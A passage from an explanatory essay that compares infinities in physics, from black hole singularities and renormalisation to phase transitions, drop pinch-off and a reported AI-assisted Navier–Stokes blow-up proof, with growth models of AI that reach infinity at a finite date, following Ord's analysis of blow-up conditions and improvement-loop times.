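Here α is a number, ℓ is a very short length, and R² stands for various squares of the curvature. The extra terms are far too small to detect under ordinary conditions, but they are larger than the first term where the curvature is large enough. Using Einstein's equations there is like keeping only the first term of a series when the later terms dominate.

Suppose ℓ is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, and α is about 1. In a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the extra terms become about as large as the original ones when √K × ℓ² is about 1, at r ≈ 10⁻²² metres. This radius is far smaller than a proton, but K is still finite there, so the theory stops being applicable before K becomes infinite. The argument assumes that the extra terms exist, which no experiment has shown, and it does not establish whether they would prevent the singularity or make it worse.

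Many physicists also use singularities as a guide to the theory they are looking for, often citing the atom as a precedent. In classical physics, an orbiting electron loses energy and falls into the nucleus, where the force becomes infinite. Quantum mechanics prevents this by giving the atom a lowest energy, at which the electron stays at a finite average distance from the nucleus. Martin Bojowald and others have built models in which a quantum theory of gravity similarly replaces the Big Bang singularity with an earlier, contracting universe or a series of discrete steps. Crowther and De Haro call this work tentative and note that the philosopher John Earman rejects the comparison with the atom. A model that removes a singularity shows that its removal is possible, but treating this as evidence for the model would be circular if the modellers had assumed from the start that the singularity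 must go.

Gary Horowitz and Robert Myers gave a reason to keep some singularities. Schwarzschild's formula also works for negative mass, and physicists can discard those solutions because they are singular. If a new theory made every such solution smooth, it would have to allow objects with ever more negative mass, and there would be no stable state of lowest energy. This argument covers a broad class of modified theories, but Horowitz and Myers acknowledged that it might not apply to a full quantum theory.

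Other people accept the singularity as a surprising but consistent feature of spacetime. Crowther and De Haro attribute this "tolerance for singularities" to Earman, who followed the physicist Charles Misner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that there is no logical contradiction in a traveller never getting older than a certain age because her path ends.

The philosopher Erik Curiel argued that singularities are no problem for general relativity because they are not part of the spacetime it describes. He also pointed out that the stretching forces near some singularities depend on how a traveller moves, so one traveller can be torn apart while another passes close by unharmed. Crowther and De Haro reply that in some cases the forces must surely grow without limit whatever path the traveller takes. Curiel has stressed that some singularities belong to a spacetime as a whole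 and cannot be traced to particular missing points. Crowther and De Haro answer that it is still unclear what exists according to such a model, because problems like unlimited curvature and the failure of determinism remain.

### Hidden singularities

A naked singularity, one without a horizon around it, would be more worrying because the known laws would not determine what came out of it. Earman imagined it disgorging lost socks and television sets showing Richard Nixon's Checkers speech. In 1969 Penrose conjectured that in realistic situations every singularity forms behind a horizon, which is now called weak cosmic censorship. His 1965 theorem does not imply this, because it establishes only that some light ray ends. Earman's tolerance of singularities depends partly on cosmic censorship, since he wrote that laws which allowed naked singularities would "perversely undermine themselves".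 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that counterexamples to various versions of the conjecture have accumulated, and that researchers are still looking for a satisfactory one.

Crowther and De Haro think a singularity is still a problem when a horizon hides it. The horizon protects people outside from unpredictable effects, but a theory that cannot determine what happens behind it is incomplete. Penrose also proposed strong cosmic censorship, which would preserve predictability inside the horizon. Rotating black holes threaten this because Einstein's equations no longer have a unique solution beyond the inner horizon. Penrose expected small disturbances to destroy the inner horizon and end spacetime there. In 2017 Mihalis Dafermos and Jonathan Luk argued that spacetime continues past it, but is too rough for the equations to apply. Crowther and De Haro conclude that strong censorship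 fails in this case, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that some versions may be false.

*Black hole singularity is a surface not a point* (2026) argues instead that disturbances almost certainly cause a collapse at the inner horizon, so the singularity in a real rotating black hole is there and not at a central ring. So even people who accept general relativity disagree about what it predicts inside an ordinary black hole.

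### Black holes without singularities

Any model of a black hole without incomplete paths has to break at least one of the assumptions of Penrose's theorem. Some models use matter with unusual properties, and others change Einstein's equations. In 2001 Pawel Mazur and Emil Mottola proposed the gravastar, an object that looks like a black hole from a distance but has a shell of fluid around a smooth interior and no singularity or horizon.

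*Geodesically Complete Regularized Schwarzschild Black Holes* (2025) changes Schwarzschild's metric near the centre. In the original solution, falling paths converge ever faster, without limit, as r approaches zero. In the modified one, this effect peaks and then weakens, so the paths never focus at the centre. The paper overstates the need for this change when it says that Hawking and Penrose showed every solution of Einstein's equations to be singular. Flat, empty spacetime is a solution in which every freely falling path continues forever.

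Quantum corrections do not always remove the singularity. *A rotating GUP black hole* (2026) applies corrections based on the generalised uncertainty principle, a proposed quantum limit on measuring short distances. Near the centre, K grows as 1/r⁴ instead of 1/r⁶, so halving r multiplies it by 16 instead of 64. K still grows without limit, and a light ray still reaches r = 0 after a finite distance. According to the paper, a common mathematical method for adding rotation can also bring a singularity back into a model that had none. Since real black holes rotate, a smooth model without rotation may not remove the singularity for them.

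### What tests outside can show

Anyone who watches a person fall into a black hole from a safe distance sees her slow down and fade, and never sees her cross the horizon. If general relativity is right, she notices nothing special as she crosses, and she can go on making observations inside. Nobody outside can receive her results, so she is in much the same position as the travellers on Yudkowsky's lost spaceship, except that she has less time. In Schwarzschild's solution, the longest possible time between the horizon and the end is:

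∫ dr / √(2M/r − 1) = πM

where the integral runs from r = 0 to r = 2M. For a black hole of 4 million solar masses, like the one at the centre of our galaxy, this is about a minute.

Even an observer who falls into a black hole could not observe the singularity. Inside the horizon of a non-rotating black hole, r = 0 is a later time rather than a place, so she could not see it in advance. With indestructible instruments, she could observe the interior and measure larger and larger curvatures, but every value she recorded before the record stopped would be finite.

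Observers outside a black hole can test general relativity in two main ways, using gravitational waves and images. In 2015 the LIGO detectors picked up gravitational waves from two merging black holes. General relativity implies that the total area of the horizons cannot shrink in a merger, and an analysis of this first signal agreed with that. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes, published images of two giant black holes in 2019 and 2022. The dark centres of the images match the shadow that Kerr's solution predicts. Researchers used simulations based on general relativity to interpret both kinds of data, so these tests are not fully independent of the theory.

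Both kinds of data come from outside the horizon. If two theories make the same predictions about everything outside and differ only about the inside, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, however good the instruments become. Such data therefore can't distinguish an ordinary black hole from one with the same exterior but a smooth centre. A gravastar is easier to test because it differs from a black hole where the horizon would be, so it could produce different signals. When Crowther and De Haro wrote in 2021, astronomers had not completely ruled out gravastars. Tests outside the horizon can also count against a whole theory, and so against whatever it implies about the interior. For example, gravitational waves and light from one event in 2017 ruled out or restricted many rivals to general relativity.

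Successful tests outside a black hole's horizon give some reason to trust general relativity inside it, and that reason is strongest just past the horizon. At the horizon of a black hole of a billion solar masses, the stretching forces are about 300 times weaker than those from Earth's gravity at its surface. Inside, the curvature does not exceed its value at the horizon of a 60-solar-mass black hole, roughly the size of the one left by the first detected merger, until r falls to about 1/65,000 of the larger black hole's horizon radius. Until then, the curvature is no stronger than it is near black holes that astronomers have already studied, although something other than strong curvature could still make the equations fail. At smaller r, the curvature exceeds anything tested, and the evidence for the theory's predictions weakens long before any quantity becomes infinite.

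## Infinite quantities in other parts of physics

Physicists can't get measurements from near the centre of a black hole, but they have studied other infinities more closely. Their theories have predicted infinite heat radiation, infinite corrections to the mass of the electron, infinitely long-range order in magnets and infinite pressure in a dripping tap. These infinities have different causes, and each theory still makes accurate predictions.

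### The ultraviolet catastrophe

The walls of a hot oven emit light, and the light inside settles into a spectrum that depends only on the temperature. In classical physics, this light vibrates in many separate patterns, called modes, much as a guitar string can sound many notes. The number of modes per unit of volume and frequency is 8πf²/c³, where f is the frequency and c is the speed of light. Each mode has the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. The energy density at frequency f is therefore:

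u(f) = (8πf²/c³) × kT

This formula, the Rayleigh–Jeans law, gives a finite value at every frequency. But the value rises with frequency and there is no highest frequency, so the total energy it predicts is infinite. Paul Ehrenfest named this the ultraviolet catastrophe in 1911.

Measured spectra rise to a peak and then fall. At 1,000 kelvin, the light in an oven has less than a thousandth of a joule of energy per cubic metre. In 1900 Max Planck found a formula that fits the measurements:

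u(f) = (8πf²/c³) × hf / (e^(hf/kT) − 1)

To derive it, he assumed that the oscillators in the walls have energies only in multiples of hf, where h is a new constant. This assumption began quantum theory. If hf is much larger than kT, an oscillator hardly ever has energy hf or more, so there is little light at high frequencies.

Planck developed his formula in response to new infrared measurements by Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum, which contradicted an older formula that already gave a finite total energy. Textbooks often wrongly describe it as his answer to the ultraviolet catastrophe. The infinity became important from 1905, when Albert Einstein pointed out that classical physics leads to it.

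The Rayleigh–Jeans law is still accurate at low frequencies. At room temperature and 10 gigahertz, a frequency that satellite broadcasters use, it overestimates the radiation by less than 0.1 per cent. For orange light at the same temperature, it overestimates the radiation by a factor of about 10³³. Radio astronomers still use the law because they don't need to add up the energy at all frequencies.

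### Infinite corrections in quantum electrodynamics

Quantum electrodynamics is the quantum theory of light and electrons. An electron's own electric field contributes to its energy, and so to its mass. When physicists calculated this contribution in the 1930s, they got infinity, because the theory includes processes at arbitrarily short distances, or equivalently at arbitrarily high energies. The theory also predicted that these processes would shift the spectral lines of hydrogen by an infinite amount. In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford measured such a shift and found that it was small.

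Physicists dealt with the problem by a method called renormalisation. They first ignore all processes above some very high energy Λ, the cut-off, so that every result is finite. Suppose the theory then gives the following value for some quantity S at energy E:

S(E) = B + c ln(Λ/E)

Here c is a known number and B is an unknown constant. If B is held fixed, S becomes infinite as Λ grows. But if someone measures S at one energy, E₁, the theory predicts its value at another, E₂:

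S(E₂) = S(E₁) − c ln(E₂/E₁)

B and Λ have cancelled, but the theory cannot predict S(E₁), which has to be measured. In quantum electrodynamics, measured values of the electron's mass and charge are enough to make all the other predictions finite. Richard Feynman, who shared a Nobel Prize for this work, still called renormalisation a "dippy process", and Paul Dirac never accepted it.

In the 1970s, Kenneth Wilson and others gave a better explanation of why renormalization works. They treated a theory such as quantum electrodynamics as an effective field theory, one that describes nature only up to some energy. Unknown physics above that energy shifts the values of a few constants, which physicists have to measure anyway. Its other effects are very small at energies far below the limit. For example, the W and Z particles are more than 150,000 times as heavy as the electron, and they change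 the prediction for the electron's magnetism by only about 3 parts in 10¹⁴.

On this view, the infinities come from applying the theory at energies where nobody has reason to trust it. The correction to the electron's mass, which is infinite without a cut-off, also grows very slowly as the cut-off Λ is raised. To a first approximation, it is (3α/2π) ln(Λ/m) as a fraction of the mass, where m is the electron's rest energy and α, the fine-structure constant, is about 1/137. Even if Λ is the Planck energy, where physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become strong, the correction is only about 18 per cent.

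The most precise test of renormalisation uses the electron's magnetic moment, its strength as a magnet. Dirac's original theory gives a value of exactly 1 in units of the Bohr magneton. In 1948 Julian Schwinger calculated the first correction as α/2π, or about 0.00116, where α is the fine-structure constant. Gerald Gabrielse's group published its latest measurement of the moment in 2023. The theoretical value depends on α, which two groups have measured by making atoms recoil from laser light.

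| Source of the value | Magnetic moment in Bohr magnetons | Uncertainty in the last two digits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement, 2023 | 1.00115965218059 | 13 |
| Theory, with α from rubidium atoms (2020) | 1.00115965218025 | 10 |
| Theory, with α from caesium atoms (2018) | 1.00115965218161 | 23 |

Theory and measurement agree to about one part in a trillion. The remaining differences are about two and four times the combined uncertainties, which could be a sign of new physics. But the two measurements of α also disagree with each other, so experimental error is at least as likely.

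Renormalisation leaves one infinity in place. The effective strength of the electric force rises with energy, and the simplest approximation gives:

α(E) = α / (1 − (2α/3π) ln(E/m))

α(E) increases with ln E at a rate proportional to its own square, so it grows hyperbolically, with the logarithm of energy in place of time. It becomes infinite at about 10²⁷⁷ gigaelectronvolts (GeV), a point known as the Landau pole. The Large Hadron Collider reaches about 10⁴ GeV, and a broader theory replaces quantum electrodynamics at around 100 GeV. The approximation also fails once α(E) is large, so the theory may not contain this infinity. None of this affects the twelve digits on which theory and experiment agree.

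### Phase transitions

Iron stops being a permanent magnet when its temperature passes 770 °C. Its atoms are themselves tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours, and heat disturbs them. The correlation length, ξ, is roughly the distance over which the direction of one atom still affects the direction of others. Near the critical temperature T_c, it follows a power law:

ξ ≈ ξ₀ |t|^(−ν), where t = (T − T_c)/T_c

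ξ₀ is about the distance between atoms, and ν is a number called a critical exponent. At T_c, ξ is infinite.

Experimenters can measure exponents by approaching T_c, even though they cannot measure an infinite length. Very different substances have the same exponents. For instance, ν is about 0.63 both for a fluid at its critical point and for a magnet whose atoms can point only up or down. Physicists call this universality and explain it with Wilson's methods, which show that most microscopic details stop mattering as ξ grows.

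One of the most precise measurements took place on the space shuttle *Columbia* in 1992. John Lipa and colleagues measured the heat capacity of liquid helium to within a few billionths of a degree of the temperature at which it becomes a superfluid. They ran the experiment in orbit because on Earth the helium's weight makes the pressure, and therefore the transition temperature, vary with depth. Their result implies that ν is 0.6709, whereas recent calculations give about 0.6718. The values agree to nearly one part in a thousand, but the difference is larger than the stated errors allow, and physicists have not explained it.

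No real sample has an infinite correlation length, because ξ cannot grow much beyond the size of the sample. A finite sample also has no perfectly sharp transition. Physicists calculate its thermal properties from a sum with one term, e^(−energy/kT), for each possible arrangement of the atoms. Each term varies smoothly with temperature, so any finite sum of them does too. A sudden jump or an infinite peak can appear only when the number of atoms is infinite.

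A finite sample has a rounded peak instead. The rounding begins when ξ is about equal to the sample's width L, which happens when t is about (ξ₀/L)^(1/ν). For a fluid with ξ₀ = 0.3 nanometres, ν = 0.63 and a critical temperature of 300 kelvin, the rounding covers less than a billionth of a degree in a container one centimetre wide, which is too little to notice. In a layer 100 nanometres thick, it covers about 0.03 degrees. In 1997 another experiment on *Columbia* detected this effect in helium between plates 57 micrometres apart.

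Philosophers disagree about what the infinite sample contributes. Robert Batterman argued in *The Devil in the Details* (2002) and later work that physicists need it to explain phase transitions and universality, and that a more detailed account of a finite sample would not provide the same explanation. Craig Callender replied that the puzzle arises from taking the mathematical definition of a phase transition too seriously. Jeremy Butterfield argued that the behaviour we want to explain already appears in large finite samples.

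Norton distinguished two things that people often confuse: the limit a quantity approaches as a system grows, and the value of that quantity in an infinite system. As a sphere grows, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches zero, but there is no infinite sphere for which the ratio is zero. Similarly, a limit can give a good approximation for large samples even if the infinite sample does not exist or behaves differently.

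The critics have the better case about prediction, because physicists can calculate how a finite sample departs from the infinite one. Batterman can answer that these calculations often take their exponents from the theory of the infinite sample, but researchers can also estimate the exponents by comparing simulations of finite samples of several sizes. The infinite sample may still give the clearest explanation of why different substances behave alike, but one can accept that explanation without believing that infinite samples exist.

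### Breaking drops

Batterman also used dripping taps as an example. Sornette and Cauwels (2014) explain in *Financial bubbles* that as the neck connecting a drop to the tap gets thinner, the stress on it rises and liquid flows out of it faster, which makes it thinner still. They compare this feedback to a fraying rope, in which each fibre that snaps puts more load on the others.

Surface tension γ squeezes a neck of radius r with a pressure of about γ/r, so the pressure becomes infinite as r approaches zero. In 1993 Jens Eggers found how the neck approaches this point according to the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for the flow of fluids:

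r ≈ 0.03 (γ/η)(t₀ − t)

Here η is the viscosity and t₀ is the time of the break. The formula does not depend on the size of the tap or on how the drop began to form. Photographs that Xiangdong Shi, Michael Brenner and Sidney Nagel published in 1994 matched the shape Eggers had predicted, although small disturbances could cause a neck to form further, thinner necks.

Suppose a liquid is 100 times as viscous as water and γ/η is 0.65 metres per second. The radius of its neck then shrinks by about two centimetres per second, so it would go from 10 micrometres to zero in half a millisecond. The equations treat the liquid as continuous, which is a very good approximation at 10 micrometres but cannot hold when the neck is a few molecules wide.

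In 2000 Michael Moseler and Uzi Landman simulated jets of propane a few nanometres wide, molecule by molecule. The random motion of the molecules changed the shape of each jet's neck and made it break sooner than the ordinary equations predict. In 2006 experimenters saw similar behaviour under a microscope, in a mixture whose surface tension was so low that thermal motion mattered at much larger sizes. In both cases, the liquid separated without infinite pressure. Sornette and Cauwels write that, for singularities in general, the real change comes slightly before the calculated one.

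### The Navier–Stokes problem

A dripping tap has a surface where liquid meets air. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether the same equations can produce an infinity inside a fluid that has no surface and cannot be compressed. For a fluid of density 1, the equations are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + η∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity, p is the pressure and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The term (u·∇)u describes how the flow carries its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion into smaller and faster whirls. The viscosity term smooths these whirls out. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof either that smooth flows in three dimensions always stay smooth or that they can break down.

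An infinite speed is hard to rule out because the fluid's energy does not prevent one. If a flow obeys the equations, so does a copy half as wide that moves twice as fast, provided the force is adjusted to match. The copy goes through the same motions in a quarter of the time and has half the energy. If a whirl turned into such a copy of itself, which then turned into a still smaller one, and so on, the whole series would take 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3 units of time. The speed would go to infinity while the energy of the whirl went to zero. This shows that the energy allows a breakdown, but it does not show that any flow develops in this way.

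On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved that a fluid can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof, which an internal AI system produced. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes the flow as a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy remains finite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem. According to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the fluid starts at rest and an outside force pushes it, which the prize rules allow, so the proof left open whether a fluid can break down without such a force.

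OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, who confirmed that the code passed this check and said his colleagues seemed to agree that the result is correct. They found the 166-page written paper almost unreadable.

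The computer checked the Lean code, not that paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found places where the written proof and the code differ. For example, the written proof bounds the size of a certain function and its derivatives using four extra derivatives of another function, while the code uses five. The code also proves a different bound on an effect of pressure, by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they want that proof to go through ordinary peer review.

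The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet awarded the prize. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) of 11 September, it wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December still referred to "claims" of a solution. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize for this result.

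On 20 November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the fluid can break down without any outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) explains that they used a computer to construct an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then argued that an exact solution lies close to it. This proof also has a Lean version, but Tao thinks the written one needs more work. A few days later, the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the Lean code states the right problem, and that numerical data the proof depends on were still unreleased. A computer has verified the claim about a fluid with an outside force, and most experts accept it,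 but the claim about an unforced fluid still needs independent checking.

Both claims are about the equations rather than real water. Sound travels through water at about 1.5 kilometres per second, and treating the water as incompressible would stop being reasonable well before the flow reached that speed. The whirls would also eventually shrink to nearly the size of molecules. A proof of breakdown shows that the equations cannot describe every flow for all time, but engineers who have tested them on pipes and wings have no reason to discard those results.

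### Four kinds of infinity

These cases and the ones from general relativity suggest four explanations for an infinity in a theory.

| Explanation | Example | What people can test |
|---|---|---|
| An artefact of measurement | The infinity in Schwarzschild's formula at the horizon | The same situation in a measure that stays finite |
| A sign of missing physics | The total energy in the Rayleigh–Jeans law | Predictions where the theory works, and where they begin to fail |
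| An idealised limit of something large but finite | The correlation length at a phase transition | How the quantity grows with the size of the sample |
| A possible real feature | The end of a falling particle's path in a black hole | Other consequences of the theory, and finite values on the way |

Changing the measure is the quickest way to check for an artefact, but a new measure can also hide a real problem. If someone recorded the radius of a drop's neck instead of the pressure in it, the radius would go smoothly to zero, but the equations would still fail when the drop broke off.

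If the infinity remains after this check, physicists look for a neglected effect that grows as the infinity approaches. For the drop, this is the motion of single molecules, and for the oven, the minimum energy hf. They can then test the theory on both sides of the point where that effect becomes important. An idealised limit is different because physicists usually know the true finite value, or at least what sets it, such as the width of the container. They chose infinity to make the calculation easier.

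Some infinities fit more than one explanation. The infinite corrections in quantum electrodynamics come from missing physics at short distances, but they also resemble an artefact, since they disappear when physicists write their predictions in terms of measured quantities. The singularity in a black hole may be a real feature or a sign of missing physics. The size of the universe may be a better candidate for a real infinity. Measurements are compatible with infinite space, but also with a finite space much larger than the part astronomers can see.

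No instrument can confirm an infinite value, so people could have good reason to believe in a real infinity only if it followed from a strongly supported theory and the other three explanations had failed.

### Accurate predictions near a false infinity

A theory that wrongly predicts an infinity can still be accurate very close to it. Suppose that in the viscous drop described above, Eggers's formula holds until the neck has a radius of 10 nanometres, and the drop then breaks at once. The formula's predicted break is half a microsecond too late. Fifty microseconds before the predicted break, when the neck's radius should be one micrometre, this timing error changes the radius by only 1 per cent. As the neck shrinks from a radius of one millimetre to 10 nanometres, the pressure in it rises 100,000-fold, as the theory predicts, but never becomes infinite.

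An infinite quantity in a model is therefore not a good reason to reject all of the model's predictions. The model's earlier successes aren't evidence for the infinity, though, because a model in which the drop breaks at 10 nanometres fits the same photographs.

Such a model can be trusted only until the effects it leaves out become important. Physicists knew the size of molecules from other experiments, so they could estimate in advance how thin a neck could get before the equations stopped describing it. In quantum electrodynamics, they can estimate how much an undiscovered heavy particle would change a prediction. Forecasting AI with a growth model that contains an infinity requires a similar estimate of when shortages of chips, power or experimental time will slow the growth. Without that estimate, a model that closely fits past data could fail after one more doubling or after twenty.

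## Growth models that reach infinity at a fixed date

Some models of AI progress give an infinite capability at a calculable date, just as the equations for a breaking drop give an infinite pressure at a calculable moment. Most of these models are built on one equation, in which the speed of progress depends on how capable AI already is. Ord has worked out which equations of this kind lead to infinity and which lead only to very fast growth. He concludes that infinity is harder to reach than recent models borrowed from economics suggest.

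### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let A be some measure of AI capability, and let dA/dt be the speed at which it rises. Many modellers assume that:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k and r are constants. The exponent r measures the strength of the feedback, since doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^r. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially from its starting value A₀. For any other r, integrating the equation gives:

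A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt

If r is less than 1, the right side rises steadily, so A grows as a power of time and its percentage growth rate falls. With r = ½, for example, A eventually grows as the square of time.

If r is greater than 1, the right side falls steadily until it reaches zero. The left side is A to a negative power, such as 1/A, which can be zero only if A is infinite. This happens at:

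t* = 1 / ((r − 1)g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. If that rate is 50 per cent a year, A becomes infinite after 2 years when r is 2, after 20 years when r is 1.1, and after 200 years when r is 1.01.

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) assumes that r changes from 1 to 2 when machines take over the engineering of AI. While people do the engineering, their ability is constant, so AI improves exponentially. Once AI matches them and takes over, its growth rate is proportional to its own level, so growth is hyperbolic. As an illustration, he measures capability by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, and supposes that people start 100 times ahead. In this case, machines catch up after about 10 years, and their capability becomes infinite 2.2 years later.

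Economists have a reason for expecting r to rise when machines take over. Ord starts from a model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In this model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work, and β is positive because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of people, the exponent of A is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. If programs do the research instead, and A is their efficiency, the number that can run on a fixed stock of chips is proportional to A. L^λ is then proportional to A^λ, which raises the exponent of A to 1 + λ − β. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 0.6 with people and 1.2 with programs.

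Ord points out that this models an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. The programs need less and less computing power, so more of them can run, but they don't become more intelligent. Developers could also use them to increase intelligence, so he treats the model as something like a lower bound.

### The blow-up condition

The speed of progress need not depend on a power of capability. It could be any function f(A), and the time needed for a small gain dA is then dA/f(A). Adding up the time for all the gains from A₀ to infinity gives:

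t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

If this integral is finite, A becomes infinite at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to be positive at every level, because otherwise growth stops at a finite level. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses the same integral test, called the Osgood condition, to prove that capability can't become infinite in a finite time if the integral is infinite.

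Super-exponential growth does not always reach infinity at a finite date. The power-law equation obscures this because in it, super-exponential growth and infinity at a finite date both begin as soon as r exceeds 1. Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = A log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so the growth is super-exponential. The time needed to reach a given A is the integral of 1/(A log A), which is log(log A) plus a constant. This also rises without limit, so A remains finite at every date. The solution is a double exponential, A₀ raised to the power e^t. The table compares three equations that all start from A = 2, with natural logarithms and time in arbitrary units.

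| Rise in A | Time if dA/dt = A | Time if dA/dt = A log A | Time if dA/dt = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 2 to 2^100 | 69 | 4.6 | Just under 0.5 |
| 2 to 2^1,000,000 | 693,000 | 13.8 | Just under 0.5 |
| 2 to infinity | Never arrives | Never arrives | 0.5 |

With A log A, the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and their sum grows without limit. With A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

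A growth rate like A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, because they learn a little from one another. Ord credits Ray Kurzweil with the same reasoning in 2003. But this is a narrow case, since ideas that get harder to find could easily slow growth to below exponential. A small change in the other direction, replacing log A with (log A)², is enough to make A infinite at a finite time.

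A growth equation that reaches infinity at a fixed date can give slower growth, over an enormous range, than one that never reaches it. Capability A reaches infinity in finite time if it grows at a rate of A^1.01 but not if it grows at a rate of A log A, yet A log A is the larger rate at every level from about 3 to about 10^281. No real measurement of capability will cover that range, so a forecaster could not tell which equation reaches infinity by seeing which gives faster growth.

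### The time one loop takes

These equations assume that every improvement immediately speeds up further improvement, but real feedback takes time. Ord compares it to the howl of a loudspeaker next to a microphone, which gets louder in steps because the sound has to travel back to the microphone each time. In AI research, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time.

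Suppose A would rise at the rate A² if gains took effect at once. Starting from 1, it would be infinite at t = 1. If developers can use each gain only at the end of a loop that lasts T, capability instead goes up in steps:

A(next) = A + T × A²

With loops of length 1, A is 2 at t = 1. With loops of length 0.1, it is about 6 at t = 1 and about 16,000 at t = 1.5. This growth is super-exponential, but A is finite on every date because only finitely many loops fit in before then, and each adds a finite amount, however large.

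Infinity is possible only if the loops themselves get shorter. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the loops add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the loops add up to more than any finite amount.

If the loop lengths have a finite sum, infinitely many loops finish within that total time, and if the gains have no finite sum, those loops raise A past every level. If the lengths have no finite sum, only finitely many loops finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite sum, A has a ceiling.

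Each condition has to hold separately, as two examples from Ord show. In the first, the nth loop takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite, because the loop times have no finite sum. In the second, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. These times add up to about 100.6 units, at which point A is infinite. A grows slowly for most of that time, though, and has reached only about 460 one unit before the end, after some 10^200 loops.

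Doubling times, which people report much more often than generation times, can mislead forecasters. Suppose every loop takes a month, and the loops bring one doubling, then two, then four, then eight. The average doubling time falls from a month to half a month, then a quarter, and so on towards zero, as it does in Solomonoff's example of computers that design faster computers. In his example, A becomes infinite after four years because the loops get shorter, but if every loop takes a month, A never becomes infinite.

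Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each improvement loop takes can shrink towards zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. AI systems can rewrite the software around a model, which controls how it uses its tools, in seconds. But that software is a small part of what makes a system good at research, so improving it alone would soon stop producing gains.

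A minimum loop length would keep growth from reaching infinity but would not prevent an explosion. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than a week. The limit takes effect after seven doublings, and at the end of the fourth year computers are 256 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. They then double every week, and a year later they are about 10^18 times their original speed. Ord thinks an explosion might go through similar phases, with AI improving exponentially at a human pace, then super-exponentially while the loops shorten, then exponentially at a machine pace, before levelling off.

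### Who expects a real infinity

Hardly anyone who uses these models predicts that capability will become infinite. According to Ord, researchers typically expect a model to stop matching reality before t*. Kurzweil, who popularised the word "singularity", preferred the A log A equation in 2003 partly because it avoids an infinity. Ord quotes him as finding it hard to explain how people could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

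In a comment on his own reply to Sumpter, Häggström said the term "singularity" was "just a manner of speaking" and that nobody should take the parallel with mathematics literally. He named the physicist Frank Tipler as an exception, but did not count him among the serious thinkers. Tipler had argued that life could process an infinite amount of information during a final collapse of the universe, a claim about cosmology that does not depend on AI improving itself.

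Recent authors are equally cautious. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that friction usually slows growth in finite systems long before it could reach infinity, and that people now use "Singularity" for any rapid take-off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, but doesn't forecast one. It studies "self-sustaining acceleration", in which the growth rate rises with the level of technology while people, chips and other outside inputs stay constant.

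Even Kendiukhov, whose model goes to infinity, writes that AI cannot reach an infinite level in practice. He keeps the infinity for convenience, because forecasters disagree about what level of capability would count as a singularity. A curve that goes to infinity passes every level they might choose, and it passes the high ones at nearly the same time. For example, the curve A = 1/(1 − t) reaches 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999. Kendiukhov also quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who describe singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

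An infinity in a growth model is nearly always a by-product of a simple equation. The modeler usually means that the equation will describe AI well for a while, so a critic has to ask for how long.

### Two curves that separate late

A worked example shows why this is hard to find out. Suppose capability follows dA/dt = A² from a starting value of 1, so that A = 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1. Suppose a rival model has a ceiling of 1,000:

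dA/dt = A²(1 − A/1000)

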